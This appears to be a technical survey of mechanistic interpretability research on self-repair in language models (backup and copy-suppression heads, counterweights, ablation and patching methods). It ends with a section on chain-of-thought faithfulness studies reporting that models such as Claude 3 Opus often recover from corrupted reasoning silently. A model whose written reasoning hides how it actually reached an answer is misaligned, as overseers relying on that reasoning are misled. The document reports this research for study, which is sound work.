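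This behaviour produces self-repair automatically. If a researcher ablates the heads that copy "Mary", the prediction of "Mary" weakens, so head 10.7 suppresses it less. When McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers and added up the responses of all later heads, the two negative name movers accounted for 39% of the total.

Most of the remaining repair came from backup heads, which respond to the name movers in the opposite way from the negative heads. When the name movers predict "Mary", the negative heads attend to "Mary" more and lower its logit, while the backup heads attend to "Mary" less and so raise its logit less. Without the name movers, the negative heads suppress "Mary" less and the backup heads copy it more, and both changes raise its logit.

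It is still unclear what the backups respond to. McDougall and colleagues took the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the logit of "Mary" and removed its influence on what later heads attend to. Most backups hardly changed, so they must depend on other information in the name movers' output, which the study did not identify.

The two suppressing heads also compensate for each other. If head 10.7 is missing, the repeated word is still a strong prediction when it reaches layer 11, and head 11.10 suppresses it more than usual.

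### A dose instead of a deletion

All these experiments compare an intact model with an ablated one. Two measurements can't show whether a component switches on after damage or responds in proportion to any change, so Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of the intervention.

In the true-or-false task, the score was the average next-token logit of words such as "True" minus that of words such as "False". The sign was reversed for false statements, so a positive score always meant a correct answer. Each true statement was paired with a false one that differed in one detail. The core is the one or two neurons in each model that carry just over half of its verdict.

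Let m be the midpoint between a core neuron's values on the two statements, and Δ its value on the partner minus its value on the current statement. A dose of λ sets the neuron to

a(λ) = m − (λ/2) × Δ

The neuron has its normal value at λ = +1 and its partner's value at λ = −1. Ahmad and colleagues also set λ to −3, −5 and −7, far outside the range between the two natural values.

An ordinary ablation sets the neuron to some value v. Solving for λ shows that this gives a dose of 2(m − v)/Δ, which differs from pair to pair. Mean ablation gives a dose near zero on average, but the dose can be large when the two natural values are close together, because Δ is then small. In this study its magnitude reached 5.1. Resample ablation with a statement from the same task changes little if that statement has the same truth value as the original, and roughly reverses the signal if it doesn't. This variation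 may explain some of the unevenness that Rushing and Nanda found, although they borrowed outputs from unrelated text, where the doses would be distributed differently.

Measuring how a later component responds takes two interventions, one nested inside the other:

1. Set the core to the chosen dose, on both the statement and its partner.
2. In this altered model, replace the later component's value with the one it takes on the partner statement, also under the altered core.

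The resulting fall in the score is the component's contribution, E. E is positive when the component supports the correct verdict and negative when it opposes it. Both runs contain the same altered core, so the loss from altering the core cancels out. E is a total effect, so it includes the component's effects through later components.

Between λ = +1 and λ = −1, Ahmad and colleagues found that E roughly follows a straight line:

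E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the component's contribution when the core carries no signal about truth, and the slope γ measures how strongly the core's signal acts through the component. The paper calls a component with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay. The first three rows below use the paper's fitted values, and the values in the last row are invented.

| Component | γ | E at +1 (intact) | E at 0 | E at −1 (reversed) |
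|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight neuron, Llama-3-8B | −0.032 | −0.047 | −0.015 | +0.017 |
| Counterweight neuron, Qwen2.5-7B | −1.16 | −2.95 | −1.79 | −0.63 |
| Relay neuron, Qwen2.5-7B | +0.049 | +0.198 | +0.149 | +0.100 |
| Dormant backup (invented) | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | +1.0 |

The Llama neuron opposes the verdict in the intact model and supports it slightly after the core is fully reversed. The Qwen neuron still opposes the verdict at full reversal and supports it only at a more extreme dose. Of the 53 components whose contribution changed sign, 32 did so, like the Qwen neuron, only after the core had gone beyond full reversal, to values outside the natural range.

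### How well the line fits

Of the 81 later components, 52 shifted against the core and are called counterweights, and 16 shifted with it and are called relays. This classification depends on the slope alone and doesn't require a close fit to a straight line. Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the statistical cutoff.

After fitting each line to doses of +1, 0 and −1, Ahmad and colleagues ran new experiments at +½ and −½. The lines predicted the new results with a typical error of 9% of the component's range and explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. Accurate predictions required separate values of "own" for true and false statements. With a single value, the predictions for Mistral were worse than guessing each component's average.

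The new doses lie between the old ones, so this test mainly shows that the response is smooth. Interpolating between neighbouring measurements and fitting a curve with a quadratic term both predicted the held-out results better than the fitted line. The true responses are therefore slightly curved, though the curvature barely changes the estimated slopes. Beyond full reversal, most responses level off and the law no longer holds.

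The slopes also have some basis in the model's weights. Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the direction in which a core neuron writes matches the directions from which a later component reads. This alignment, computed without running the model, had a rank correlation of 0.55 to 0.82 with the size of the slope. But it doesn't distinguish counterweights from relays, and it predicted the component's effect in the intact model about as well as it predicted the size of the slope. It therefore identifies components that are strongly coupled to the core, but not which of them will compensate.

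To test components they had not chosen themselves, they used the IOI circuit. They swapped the names in each sentence and used two name movers, 9.6 and 9.9, as the core. Ten of the circuit's heads come late enough to respond. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes: the copy suppression head 10.7, five backups, and the third name mover, 10.0. Head 10.7 had a slope of −0.89, seven times as steep as the next steepest.

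Two of the other three heads hardly responded. The response of the third, 11.10, was curved, apparently because it responds to the name movers largely through head 10.7. When Ahmad and colleagues added 10.7 to the core, and so controlled its value too, the response of 11.10 became nearly straight. The exact count of seven depends on including measurements from the intact model. Without them, two of the seven heads drop out and one that the core can't influence is added.

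The evidence for the law thus comes from four models on one true-or-false task, measured at a single token, and from one small circuit. Ahmad and colleagues leave open whether the law holds when a model writes longer text.

### Switched on or released?

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the apparent repair is the release of opposition that was already present. A component activated by damage should stay constant while the core weakens slightly and change only past some threshold, but most of the components they tested began to shift at the slightest weakening applied.

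Gong and colleagues, by contrast, describe the IOI backups as dormant heads that an ablation activates. When they ranked heads by how much ablating each one affected the intact model, a backup had only a 60% chance of ranking above a randomly chosen other head. When they ranked heads by how much each one's importance grew after they ablated the name movers, the chance was 94%.

The two accounts conflict less than their wording suggests. Ahmad and colleagues define a counterweight by its slope, so a component can qualify without opposing anything in the intact model. The invented backup in the table contributes nothing at first, so it would look dormant in a single ablation. But its influence grows steadily as the core weakens, so it also counts as a counterweight.

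The IOI backups look more like this invented row than like an erasure neuron. Gong and colleagues measured a small positive contribution from them in the intact model, and McDougall and colleagues found that the name movers reduce the backups' attention to names. The ablation removes this restraint on the backups, whereas in head 10.7 it removes opposition to the answer. Ahmad and colleagues are right that the coupling existed beforehand in both cases, but their phrase "standing opposition" fits head 10.7 much better than the backups.

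Neighbouring layers show a related mixture of reduced erasure and replacement. Patrawala and colleagues found that when they removed a layer's contribution completely, the next layer's output stopped opposing that contribution and pointed partly in the same direction. Reduced erasure could only bring the opposition down to zero, so the next layer must also have replaced something. The effect was strongest in early layers. The researchers caution that complete removal puts the model in a state it never meets in normal use, and that the replacement may have a separate cause.

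Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that their data do not rule out a true switch, a component that has almost no coupling to the core in the intact model and becomes active only under ablation. Finding one would take graded interventions on many components, including ones that researchers didn't select for their vocabulary.

### The 30% and the 4.5%

Ahmad and colleagues also checked whether normalization could explain the responses they measured, and put its share at no more than 4.5%. The earlier 30% comes from a different intervention and measures a different quantity, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict.

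Rushing and Nanda deleted the outputs of attention heads, which tends to shrink the residual stream. Ahmad and colleagues replaced a neuron's value with one from the opposite statement, so the stream kept a signal of similar size. At full reversal, the rescaling factor stayed within 2.4% of 1 in five of six combinations of model and statement type, and reached 1.08 in the sixth. At stronger doses, the injected value is larger than the one it replaces. On true statements in Gemma and Qwen, the stream then grew, and normalization reduced the logits instead of amplifying them.

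The measured quantities differ even more. Rushing and Nanda counted the effect of rescaling on the entire logit, while Ahmad and colleagues measured its effect on the contribution of one later neuron. Rescaling by a factor of 1.02 raises a logit of 15 by 0.3, but it changes a neuron's contribution of −1 only to −1.02. That change works slightly against compensation, and no positive factor could make the contribution positive.

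The 4.5% is the largest value among three featured neurons, from Qwen at the most extreme dose. The largest value at full reversal was 0.6%. The check covered Llama, Gemma and Qwen but not Mistral, with 50 pairs of statements for each model. Ahmad and colleagues say the result does not apply to deletions, where they would still hold the normalization fixed. The 30% is therefore still a rough estimate for deleted heads.

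### Why training produces compensation

Normalization repair follows from arithmetic when components tend to write in similar directions. The responses of later heads and neurons are harder to explain. McGrath and colleagues point out that these responses protect the model against damage that never occurs in normal use, which looks like a waste of parameters.

The Hydra study had already ruled out dropout as a necessary cause, and McDougall and colleagues likewise found a weaker form of copy suppression in Pythia models trained without dropout. Dropout may even prevent the opposition between neighbouring layers, which Patrawala and colleagues suggest as a possible reason why GPT-2 and Phi lack it. The model families also differ in many other ways, so testing this would require comparing models that differ only in dropout.

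McGrath and colleagues conjecture a related explanation, which they call "natural dropout". Training adjusts a network's weights in many small steps, some of which may accidentally break a component. A network that tolerates such failures would have an advantage during training, even if the tolerance is useless afterwards. They also mention an alternative, superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so features share components.

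The main counterweights and the opposition between neighbouring layers both appear during pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. In the open model OLMo 7B, Patrawala and colleagues saw no consistent opposition after 5% of pretraining, but it had appeared by 21% and grew stronger afterwards. Ahmad and colleagues found the counterweights in versions of the four models that had only been pretrained, so later training to follow instructions cannot be what creates them.

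Another possibility is that the responding components are useful in the intact model, and that compensation is a side effect. Copy suppression, for example, lowers the model's prediction error. Without the direct effect of head 10.7, GPT-2 Small goes from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. McDougall and colleagues speculate that such heads form to curb overconfidence or to correct crude copying by earlier layers, but they did not track how the heads developed during training to test this.

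Patrawala and colleagues suggest a similar use for the opposition between layers. One layer may write several candidate interpretations into the stream, and the next may remove those that don't fit the context. For the last digits of "1,808,202", the candidates could be "hundred", "thousand" and "million". Consistent with this, the next layer almost completely cancelled some directions in the previous layer's output and reinforced others by about half. Patrawala and colleagues have not tested the hypothesis directly.

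The broadest proposal is iterative inference, which Rushing and Nanda discuss as a speculative explanation. On this view, the residual stream carries a provisional prediction, and each layer updates it to reduce the remaining error. Several heads can make the same correction, and the earliest one that detects the error makes it. If a researcher ablates that head, the error remains in the stream, and a later head can correct it.

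The IOI backups fit this picture well. On ordinary text, they sometimes copy names even without ablation. The backups also began to copy names when Rushing and Nanda fed them the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Some heads also contribute less when their own output is added to their input. In GPT-2 Medium, adding the output of head 21.1 back into its input at three times its normal strength reduced the head's direct effect, and the reduction grew with the amount added. Other heads contributed more when their output was added back.

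Considerable evidence also counts against iterative inference as a complete account. Rushing and Nanda report, from informal observation, that induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token do not seem to have backups. Later measurements of induction heads have been mixed. The IOI circuit also contains heads whose only known use is to steer later name movers. Such a chain depends on particular heads in a particular order, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each layer improves the same draft.

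## How can a component's effect be measured when backups exist?

An ordinary ablation measures a component's total effect, which includes any compensation by other components. To measure the component's own contribution, a researcher has to change the experiment, for example by keeping later components from responding or by removing the backups too. These procedures measure different quantities, so two of them can give different results for the same head and both be correct.

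### Freezing later components

The simplest way to exclude compensation is to keep later components from responding to the change. The researcher runs the intact model and saves the output of every component. In a second run, the researcher replaces the output of the component under study and fixes the output of every later component to its saved value. The resulting change in the logit is the component's direct effect.

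If the freeze covers everything, including the final normalization, multiplying the component's output by the unembedding gives the same answer with less work. Freezing is more informative when it covers only a few suspected backups. Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers of the IOI circuit and then held a set of heads X at the outputs they had in the intact model:

freezing loss(X) = margin with name movers removed − margin with name movers removed and X frozen

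Freezing X shows how much of the recovery depends on X being able to respond. Freezing the eight documented backups lowered the margin by 0.57, while freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with a lot of variation. The 0.57 drop is only about half of the 1.11 increase in the backups' direct contribution, presumably because other components also respond to the freezing.

A large freezing loss doesn't show that the frozen heads are backups. Eight heads chosen by a gradient-based ranking gave a loss of 1.36, although none of them was a documented backup. Frozen heads keep doing whatever they did in the intact model, which can include pushing against the right answer. Another ranking repeatedly selected the copy suppression head 10.7, and the set it chose had a loss of 1.62.

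Researchers can freeze normalization in the same way. Gong and colleagues recorded the mean and divisor that each normalization layer used in the intact run, then reused them in the ablated runs. This measures the effect of an ablation without rescaling. For a head in the last layer of a Pythia model, where rescaling is the only possible response, freezing normalization removes all of the measured self-repair. But the real model does rescale, so the result describes what the head contributed, which can differ from what would happen if the head failed.

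Freezing is unsuitable for measuring components that act through others. If an early head only supplies information to a later one, freezing the later head blocks the early head's whole effect, so the measured effect is zero however much the model relied on the early head.

### Following a single path

Path patching, which researchers used to find the name movers, falls between freezing everything and freezing nothing. The researcher replaces a component's output, but only one chosen target receives the replacement. If the target is a later head and the researcher lets that head's changed output reach the logits, the result is the component's effect along that route.

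Heimersheim and Nanda explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) that path patching can distinguish two arrangements that look identical in an ordinary ablation. In the first, component A affects the output only through component B. In the second, A affects the output directly, while B reads A's signal and strengthens or cancels it. Patching the direct path from A to the output has an effect only in the second arrangement, which also describes the name movers (A) and the copy suppression head (B).

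A model has many paths. GPT-2 Small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, not counting MLP layers or longer routes. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend starting with large pieces of the network and using path patching last, to test particular connections. A path can also have a backup, so blocking it may change little if the same information reaches the output by another route.

### Removing several components together

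Freezing also can't distinguish replacement from erasure. In the earlier example of partial compensation, an early component adds 1 to a logit, and a later one either adds 0.7 when the early one is absent or subtracts 0.7 when it is present. The table lists how far the logit falls under each intervention.

| Intervention | Replacement | Erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the early component | 0.3 | 0.3 |
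| Remove the early component, freeze the later one | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Remove the later component | 0 | −0.7 (the logit rises) |
| Remove both | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Removing both components measures their combined contribution, which differs between the two cases here. A common measure of redundancy is the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects. That value is 0.7 in both columns, so reporting it alone again fails to distinguish the cases.

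It is hard to know which components to remove together. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) points out that only testing every possible combination would guarantee finding every redundant part. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three, and the number keeps growing with the size of the set.

Searching for the set of heads whose removal does the most damage isn't a good way to find backups, because a large joint effect can also mean that the removal has broken some other part of the task. Removing the name movers and the documented backups leaves the right name ahead in 71% of prompts. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and the eight heads from the gradient-based ranking instead, the figure fell to 18%.

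### Removal and restoration

All the experiments so far start with a working run and damage it. A researcher can also start with a run that gives the wrong answer and repair it. For example, the two prompts might be "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". In a removal experiment, the model reads the Colosseum prompt, and one component gets its output from the Louvre prompt. In a restoration experiment, the model reads the Louvre prompt, and one component gets its output from the Colosseum prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first noising and the second denoising. Removal tests whether a component is necessary for the answer "Rome", and restoration tests whether it is sufficient to bring that answer back.

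These are not symmetric. Let A and B be two components that feed into a third, each sending 1 for a correct signal and 0 for a corrupted one. If the third component acts as an OR gate, one correct input is enough, but if it acts as an AND gate, both inputs have to be correct.

| A | B | A OR B | A AND B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removal starts in the top row and changes one input. The OR gate still outputs 1 in both middle rows, so A and B each look irrelevant, although removing both would stop the output. Restoration starts in the bottom row, and correcting either input switches the OR gate on, so both are detected. The AND gate gives the opposite results, because removing either input switches it off, but restoring one has no effect while the other is still corrupted.

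Restoring a late component's output can also make that component seem solely responsible for a result that depends on earlier ones. In a hypothetical circuit described by Heimersheim and Nanda, an early head copies the word "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that detects both words then predicts "Prize". On a prompt of random words, restoring only the neuron's output is enough to bring back "Prize", because the saved output already reflects what the head copied. Restoring only the head's output has no effect on the prediction, because the neuron also needs "Peace", which is still missing.

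In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) search for a circuit once by removal and once by restoration, then compare the connections found. They classify a connection that only removal finds as part of an AND gate, and one that only restoration finds as part of an OR gate. They treat a connection that both find as one term of a sum, where each input has an effect regardless of the others. Running both searches roughly doubles the work, whereas testing all combinations would soon become impossible.

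Chen and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 Small with three simple language tasks, including IOI. At equal numbers of connections, removing the circuit found by the combined search damaged the model more than removing one found by removal alone, which suggests that the combined search found redundant parts the other missed. In the IOI circuit, the inputs to an OR gate nearly always came from heads with the same function, as one would expect of backups. However, the combined search's circuits were no better at reproducing the intact model's behaviour, and Chen and colleagues describe the benefit as mainly theoretical. The sorting also depends on the two searches returning circuits of about the same size. If one returns a larger circuit, some ordinary terms of a sum are misclassified.

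The OR gate also explains why automated searches can return different circuits for the same task. A search that removes components one by one and tests A first will discard it, because removing A changes nothing while B is in place. B then looks essential because its backup is gone, so the search keeps it. A search that started with B would keep A instead.

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates, but the comparison holds only in part. Both inputs of an OR gate are active in the intact model, whereas a backup may output almost nothing until the primary component fails. Restoration misses such a backup too, because the researcher copies its near-zero output from the working run into the damaged one. The IOI backups fall between these cases, since they contribute a little in the intact model. Mueller advises also setting inactive components to high values to see whether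 that produces the behaviour. This would detect an inactive backup, but it also puts the component in a state that may never occur naturally.

Tests of necessity and sufficiency can give different answers even where nobody has looked for backups. *Through the Looking Glass* examined a small model in which a prediction failed when 13 components were removed, counting single neurons and single channels of attention heads as components. But eight were enough to produce the prediction when everything else at that position was set to zero. Neither number is the true size of the circuit, because the first counts necessary parts and the second counts sufficient ones.

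### Gradients and effects that cancel

Removal and restoration both need a separate run for every component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion places to intervene in a 70-billion-parameter model reading a prompt of 1,024 tokens, if each neuron at each position is one place. Researchers therefore often estimate the effects from gradients. A gradient says how fast the output score changes when a component's output changes slightly, and the model can compute it for all components in one backward pass. The estimate, known as attribution patching, is

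estimated effect = (replacement output − original output) · gradient

The gradient estimate treats the rest of the network as linear, and this approximation is worst where compensation is strong. Suppose removing a head directly lowers the score by 1.0, and later components restore 0.9. The true total effect is −0.1. If the gradient overstates the restoration by 10%, at 0.99, the estimated total effect is −0.01, which is ten times too small, and the head drops out of the ranking.

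Kramár and colleagues propose a fix called GradDrop. It computes the gradients again for each layer, pretending that this layer can't respond. This is equivalent to freezing the layer's output. For a model with L layers, the score is

score = (|estimate without layer 1| + … + |estimate without layer L|) / (L − 1)

The divisor is L − 1 because dropping the component's own layer sets its direct effect to zero. Suppose the head sits in layer 1 of a four-layer model, and all the restoration runs through layer 3. The four estimates are 0, −0.01, −1.0 and −0.01. Their absolute values sum to 1.02, so the score is 1.02/3 = 0.34. This differs from both the direct effect (−1.0) and the total effect (−0.1), but it is large enough to put the head back on the list of candidates, which Kramár and colleagues then check with real interventions.

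The improved method, AtP*, combines GradDrop with a correction for attention weights close to 0 or 1, where gradients are also unreliable. In an example on Pythia-12B, most of the improvement for attention came from the attention-weight correction. GradDrop made a difference for a few neurons whose effects the original method had badly underestimated. Two of the three worst cases had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, which is consistent with direct and indirect effects cancelling. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect routes.

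*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) keeps the fast estimate but corrects it for components where it looks unreliable, by adding a term for the curvature of the response. Flagging 7% of the components in Pythia-410M for correction reduced the median error by 10%, and flagging 19% in Gemma-2-2B reduced it by 30%.

Better estimates don't solve the problem of backups, because these methods estimate the effect of removing one component from an otherwise intact model. For an input to an OR gate, the correct estimate is zero.

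### Conditional co-ablation

Mueller notes that a researcher can expose a backup by first removing the component it replaces. Gong and colleagues turned this into a ranking method, conditional co-ablation. It requires a primary set, meaning components already known to matter, and compares what each remaining component does with and without that set:

1. Run the intact model, and run it again with the candidate removed. The difference in the logits is the candidate's ordinary effect.
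2. Run the model with the primary set removed, and again with the primary set and the candidate removed. The difference is the candidate's conditional effect.
3. Subtract the size of the ordinary effect from the size of the conditional effect.

The resulting score measures how much the candidate's effect grows. A backup scores high, a component that is equally important in both states scores zero, and one that loses importance scores below zero. The later component in the erasure example scores below zero because it has nothing left to cancel once the early one is gone, so the method finds replacement but not erasure.

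The size of an effect takes all possible next tokens into account. If v is the change in each token's logit, p the probabilities in the intact model, and v̄ the average of v weighted by p, then

size(v) = Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²

averaged over the prompts. This is the variance of the logit changes. It ignores a shift that all logits share, which would not affect the prediction, and gives more weight to tokens that the model considers likely.

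In an example with two candidates, b and n, the intact model gives "Mary" a probability of 80% and "John" 20%, and no other tokens are possible. A primary component raises the logit of "Mary" by 2. If the primary is missing, b raises that logit by 2 instead. Candidate n does nothing.

| Removed | Boost to "Mary" |
|---|---|
| nothing | 2 |
| b | 2 |
| n | 2 |
| primary | 2 |
| primary and b | 0 |
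| primary and n | 2 |

Both candidates have an ordinary effect of zero. After the primary is gone, removing b lowers the logit of "Mary" by 2, and the size of this change is 0.8 × 0.4² + 0.2 × 1.6² = 0.64. So b scores 0.64 and n scores 0.

A network of this kind is the basis of Gong and colleagues' proof that a backup can look irrelevant in the intact model. Let q be 1 if the primary is present and 0 if it is not, and let a be the activation of b. The boost to "Mary" is

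boost = 2 × [q + (1 − q) × a]

Both b and n have an activation of 1 in the intact model. With q = 1, the term containing a is zero, so removing b changes nothing, and the derivative of the boost with respect to a is 2 × (1 − q) = 0. Candidate n doesn't appear in the formula, so its removal effect and derivative are zero too. Any score that depends only on a component's activation, derivative and single-removal effect is therefore the same for b and n. With q = 0, the boost becomes 2a, and all of it comes from b.

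The expression in brackets is an OR gate because it equals 1 whenever q or a is 1. The proof therefore doesn't rule out finding b by restoration, which begins with a damaged run. It also doesn't cover measurements that relate one component to another.

If the primary set has two members, s and t, the change in the candidate's effect is exactly the sum of its interaction with s, its interaction with t, and an interaction that exists only among all three. The method measures this sum without measuring each part, so the number of passes through the prompts grows in proportion to the number of candidates. It took 283 passes for the 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 Small. Measuring only the pairwise interactions with the three name movers would have taken 567.

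### How well it finds backups

Gong and colleagues compared several rankings of the heads in GPT-2 Small, with the three name movers as the primary set. They scored each ranking by its ROC-AUC, the chance that it places a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen head that isn't a backup. A random ranking would score about 0.5.

| How the heads were ranked | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of single removal, intact model | 0.603 |
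| AtP* with GradDrop, intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of removal after the name movers are gone | 0.758 |
| Growth in the AtP* score | 0.938 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

Most of the gain comes from comparing the two states. The gradient method does almost as well once researchers compute it in both states and subtract. Conditional co-ablation doesn't require gradients or a researcher to specify the correct answer.

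The intact model also contained more information than one would infer from the 0.665. Ranking heads by how closely their activity correlates with the name movers' activity gave 0.93, and ranking them by their attention to the right name gave 0.96. The attention ranking works only if the researcher already knows what the backups do.

A ROC-AUC of 0.941 can also make the ranking seem more precise than it is when only eight of 141 heads are documented backups. The top eight heads in the ranking included four documented backups, and the top 20 included about six. Some of the others may be backups that the original study missed, since freezing the top eight lowered the margin by 0.90, more than freezing the documented backups did.

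Rescaling doesn't explain the result. When Gong and colleagues froze the divisors in the normalization layers, the ROC-AUC rose to 0.983. The documented backups kept about 80% of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads fell below zero.

The ranking depends on removing the right components. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for ones that matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. When they used the 16 best matches as the primary set, the ROC-AUC was about 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. So the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, not to any disturbance of similar size.

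They also added the top eight heads to an IOI circuit that lacked backups. In a completeness test with the name movers removed, this shrank the gap between the circuit's loss of margin and the full model's from 0.47 to 0.24, while the gap was 0.50 with random heads added instead. Adding the heads with the largest effects after the removal shrank it further, to 0.18, although only one of them was a documented backup. A small gap therefore shows that the circuit responds by the right amount, but it is weak evidence that the circuit contains the right heads.

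Only GPT-2 Small has documented backups to compare with. In the induction tests on eight other models, the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation always beat random ones. However, ranking heads by single removal did better in three of those models, and AtP* did slightly better on average. Gong and colleagues also tested on GPT-2 Small whether a head's score predicted how much of the repair it carried. The relation was positive in 11 of 12 cases but weak, with an average rank correlation of 0.12. Conditional co-ablation has a clear advantage over older methods for the IOI backups, but its advantage elsewhere is uncertain.

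The researcher must supply the set of primary components, and the method can't find it for them. The set doesn't have to be complete, as one name mover gave the same ROC-AUC of 0.94 as all three. Including the wrong components does more harm, as adding one unrelated head to the three name movers lowered the ROC-AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. For a behaviour nobody has studied, the researcher would have to find the primary components first, which is hard to do by removing one component at a time when compensation is strong.

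### When ablation overstates importance

An ablation can also make a part look more important than it is, if it destroys something besides the part's own contribution.

*Beyond receptive fields* (Tian, 2026) gives an example from convolutional networks that label each position of a long sequence, such as a genome. Some blocks in these networks are meant to let each position draw on more distant ones. Their normalization layers also average over the whole sequence, which gives every position a summary of all the others. Removing a block also removes its normalization layers, and so part of this second source of information. Tian compared the loss from removing the blocks with the loss from training a new network without them. Removal made the blocks look 8.3 times as valuable as retraining did on simulated genomes, and 16.1 times as valuable on real ones.

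A network trained without a part can learn to compensate for its absence, so some difference between removing the part and retraining without it is normal. But the two methods gave nearly the same results when each position was normalized separately, so the shared path must explain most of the gap. Transformers already normalize each token separately, and these figures don't apply to them.

In language models, the main risk comes from the replacement value. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can hurt performance. It deletes information the model needed, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure, and it may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. If a name mover's output is replaced with its output on a sentence about Tom, the model loses support for "Mary" and gains support for "Tom". A value that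 fits no input can push later layers into states that training did not prepare them for. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports this objection to both zero and mean ablation.

Li and Janson propose to use the replacement that does the least damage. In optimal ablation, the component outputs the same constant a* on every input, chosen to keep the model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones:

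a* = the value a that minimizes the average difference between the predictions of the ablated and the intact model

The constant with the lowest average loss does no more damage on average than any other replacement that ignores the current input. Suppose resample ablation draws one of two values with equal probability, and these cause losses of 0.2 and 0.6. The average loss is 0.4, but using the better value every time would reduce it to 0.2. The same holds for any number of values, because an average can't be lower than its smallest member. Since the constant also carries no information about the input, Li and Janson attribute all of resample ablation's extra loss to spoofing.

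For the median head or MLP layer in GPT-2 Small on the IOI task, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 18% of that under resample ablation and 33% of that under mean ablation. Measured against optimal ablation, zero ablation overstates the importance of a typical component about ninefold.

The replacement value affects restoration experiments too. Li and Janson hid the subject of factual prompts from GPT-2 XL and then restored groups of five attention layers at the last token. When they hid the subject with random noise, the best group recovered 20% of the lost probability, and a range of middle layers recovered 7% on average. When they used an optimal constant instead, the best group recovered 43% and the middle layers less than 2%, so the important layers stood out much more clearly.

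In general, no formula gives the best constant to replace a component's output. Li and Janson start with the component's average output and improve it step by step, and *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, does the same. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) derives a formula for an approximate version of the problem and uses it to choose which neurons to delete permanently from a network.

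Gong and colleagues also varied the replacement value. Ranking heads by single removal identified the IOI backup heads better with mean ablation (ROC-AUC 0.753) than with zero ablation (0.603). Conditional co-ablation still did better, scoring between 0.941 and 0.974 with all four replacement values they tried.

Optimal ablation doesn't correct for compensation by backups. Later components can respond while the researcher searches for the best constant, so the search favours values that let the backups work well. For example, the optimal loss from ablating either input of an OR gate alone is zero. The method protects against overstating a component's importance, but it may hide more compensation than a cruder replacement would.

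## What does a reasoning model do when a step of its written reasoning is removed or corrupted?

A model often writes a missing step again, but only if the experiment lets it keep writing. Many experiments don't.

### Three ways to damage a chain of thought

Most tests go back to Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), who in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* cut chains short, inserted mistakes, paraphrased the reasoning or replaced it with filler dots. Such tests follow three designs, and the table shows each one applied to the theatre problem, where 17 rows of 24 seats and 380 ticket holders leave 28 seats empty.

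| Design | What the model sees | How it can still answer 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the chain and force an answer | "There are 17 rows of 24 seats." | It multiplies and subtracts without writing anything |
| Damage a step and keep the later text | The line with 408 is gone, but "408 − 380 = 28" remains | It copies 28 from the remaining text |
| Damage a step, drop the later text and let the model continue | "17 × 24 = 418" | It writes the multiplication again |

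A model can rewrite a removed or corrupted step only if the experiment lets it continue its reasoning after the edit. Otherwise, it can recover only by working out the step without writing it or by using the intact text.

Forced answering shows how much of the remaining work a model can do silently, and current reasoning models can do a lot. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* tested four of them on two mathematics benchmarks. Depending on the model and benchmark, between 61% and 93% of the steps in a correct chain could be cut from the end without making the forced answer wrong. In six of the eight combinations, the model needed only the first step of the median chain to answer correctly. Even on the hardest problems of one benchmark, between 46% and 85% of the steps could be cut.

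The filler test deletes even more. In the version that *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses, a single "..." replaces the whole chain, and the score is

F = 1 if the answer changes, and 0 if it stays the same

A score of 0 counts as evidence that the chain was unfaithful, but as with forced answering, the model may still have used the chain in the ordinary run.

### Visible and silent recovery

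If a model can keep writing after its reasoning is altered, a reader can check how it recovered. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), Yee, Li and colleagues took correct chains of thought from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3 70B on school-level word problems, changed one number by up to 3, removed everything after it and let the model finish. They then checked the continuations by hand.

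In an example from Yee and colleagues, a reasoning chain contains the error "3 x 8 = 22" when calculating how many legs three spiders have. In one possible continuation, the model writes "Oops, I made a mistake!" and recalculates 24. In another, it repeats the 22 and then concludes that there are 24 legs. Yee and colleagues call the first recovery faithful and the second unfaithful. They also count a recovery as faithful if the model doesn't mention a mistake but redoes the calculation or writes the right number immediately after the error.

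On GSM8K, a widely used set of such problems, the three models recovered from calculation errors at these rates:

| Model | All recoveries | Visible in the text | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79% | 52% | 27% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70% | 3% | 66% |
| Llama-3 70B | 42% | 1% | 41% |

GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus recovered about equally often, but GPT-4 usually wrote out how it recovered and Claude hardly ever did. When a model recovers without showing how, the right value must have come from somewhere other than the written calculation. The model may have worked it out within its forward passes, or it may have memorized the answer, since GSM8K had been public for years.

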